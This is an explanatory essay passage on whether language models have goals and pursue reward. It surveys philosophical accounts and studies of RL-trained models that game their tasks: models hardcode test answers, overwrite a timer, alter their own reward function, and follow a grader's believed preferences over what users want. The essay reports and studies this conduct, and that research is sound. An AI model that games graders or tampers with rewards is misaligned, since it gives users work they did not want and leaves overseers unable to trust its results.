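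In a follow-up on his site TurnTrout, Turner withdraws one of his original arguments. He had reasoned that a system early in RL wouldn't have learned about reward, so training couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. People likewise come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model has already learned about reward from text before RL begins. If it sometimes reasons about what will score well, and this leads to high scores, RL can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce it spontaneously.

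### Goals as explanations

Other philosophers judge whether a system has goals by how well goals explain what it does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note that people ordinarily explain the complex behaviour of humans and animals by what they believe, want and intend. If language models have such states, their behaviour can be explained in the same way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom *AI Wellbeing* quotes, held that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well.

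This approach, called interpretationism, often disagrees with Butlin's:

| System | Is it an agent on Butlin's account? | Would a goal explain its behaviour well? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written chess program that searches ahead | No, because it didn't learn | Yes |
| Base model continuing assorted texts | No | No single goal fits all its output |
| Base model in a loop, with a goal in its prompt | No | Often, if it keeps to the prompt |
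| Football policy trained by RL | Yes | Yes |
| Exact copy of that policy, trained by imitation | No | Yes, equally well |

On the interpretationist view, whether a language model has goals depends on how it behaves. Writing one token at a time and being trained to match the data are only indirect evidence, because they may lead an observer to expect certain behaviour. This view makes the question easier to investigate. It also probably fits better with why people worry about AI systems' goals, since an exact copy of a dangerous system would be just as dangerous. But it blurs the line between having a goal and behaving as if one had it.

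It is still hard to say what counts as good evidence that a model has goals. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* argues that asking a model which of two things it prefers isn't enough, because people show what they value by working for it. A better test would make the outcome depend on what the model does. For instance, a tester could tell a model that solving a puzzle will bring about an outcome it has said it prefers, then check whether it solves more puzzles than when the outcome is one it dislikes. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both internal representations and dispositions to act, and concludes that the evidence is not decisive.

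### Tests for reward-seeking

Since 2025, evidence has accumulated that RL-trained models cheat on their tasks. For example, a model asked to write a function may insert the answers that the tests check for. People call this reward hacking, but Turner distinguishes it from pursuing reward for its own sake. A model that hardcodes answers has found an unintended way to meet a specification, and it may not be pursuing the score. The Anthropic study *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* gradually led a model towards altering its own reward function, but the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The distinction isn't always clear. One reader of Turner's follow-up mentioned a model that was told to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it always returned zero.

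A model that wants a good grade and a model that wants to do the task well behave the same way whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tries to distinguish them by changing what a model believes about the grader. The researchers fine-tune the model on artificial documents saying that the grader rewards something that conflicts with what users or developers want. They then measure how often the model does what each party prefers. For example, if the documents said that graders reward code without comments, but a user wanted comments, leaving them out would be a sign that the model was siding with the grader.

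The researchers applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. On coding and alignment tasks, these versions often followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers, and this tended to increase during the run. The researchers also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b deliberately trained to reward-hack. Its average shift in behaviour towards the grader's preference was 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

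This is better evidence of reward-seeking than cheating alone, because the model's behaviour follows what it believes about the grader. It is also evidence against the idea that RL only strengthens habits of doing the task. But it falls short of what Turner says would prove him wrong. He asks for a model that, as a result of ordinary RL, chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. The model must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. Doing what the grader is known to reward doesn't require tampering. The 86% comes from a model deliberately trained to cheat, and the o3 versions had not received the safety training that a released model gets.

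A model's written reasoning can be ambiguous evidence of its goals. Turner lists several readings of "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a way of talking about AI that it learned from its corpus, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for itself.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies what happens when RL rewards misbehaviour in models trained to have a particular character, tries to separate some of these. In one test, a user opens a request by claiming to be one of the assistant's graders. Another model reads the assistant's private reasoning, but not its final answer, and records whether the reasoning mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it raises the possibility of a test. Each judgment must be supported with an exact quotation. The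 test can therefore distinguish a model that notices the claim and ignores it from one that complies because of it, but it can't show why the grader's wishes influenced the model.

### Could the models be imitating cheats?

Internet text describes plenty of cheating, including students who copy answers, programmers who fake test results and, in many articles, AI systems that exploit their reward functions. A model trained to match such text might cheat without having learned to do so from reward. Turner suggests that models may learn the stereotype that clever AI always seeks reward, later identify themselves as clever AI, and act accordingly.

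There is some evidence for this. *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* reports the effect its title describes. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that the study measured sycophancy and what it calls task gaming, which means achieving a task in letter but not in spirit. One example, from another dataset, is a haiku made mostly of the words "tree" and "leaf" because the user said nature words would be counted. Reading about cheating can apparently make a model behave in these ways, but that doesn't show it cares about a reward signal.

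EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Getting models to cheat through RL was harder than the researchers expected. After supervised fine-tuning on examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried the cheating over to other coding problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did. So training a model to imitate cheating can lead it to cheat on problems outside the examples, but how far this goes depends on the model.

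Imitation alone doesn't easily explain why o3 sided with the grader more often as its RL run went on, since it had already been trained on the corpus. But RL can make a habit learned from the corpus more common. Suppose a model cheats by hardcoding answers in 1% of its attempts and always passes the tests that way, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. If a developer trains the model only on the attempts that pass, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by five, so the share of cheating rises from 1% to 4.8%, then 20% and then 56%. Reward makes cheating common here after imitation introduces it. This can happen without the model having any concept of a grader, so we learn more from a test that changes its beliefs about the grader than from counting how often it cheats.

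To find out how much the corpus contributes, Turner proposes training a model on text that never mentions RL, reward hacking or AI alignment, then applying RL and looking for reward-seeking. If it still appeared, imitation of stories about AI couldn't be the cause, although the model would still have read about people who cheat.

Imitation and goals can both be part of the explanation for a language model's behavior. Marks and colleagues consider it an open question whether a chatbot has any source of agency outside its Assistant character. If RL makes that character more like a student who will do anything for a good mark, the character's aim came from human writing, but the system will still act on that aim when it has tools.

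The tested models all write from left to right, but the argument from RL doesn't depend on that. DiffusionGemma, which generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, was also rewarded for good answers in its last stage of training. A researcher could fine-tune it on documents about what its grader rewards and check whether its answers start to follow those criteria instead of what the user wants.
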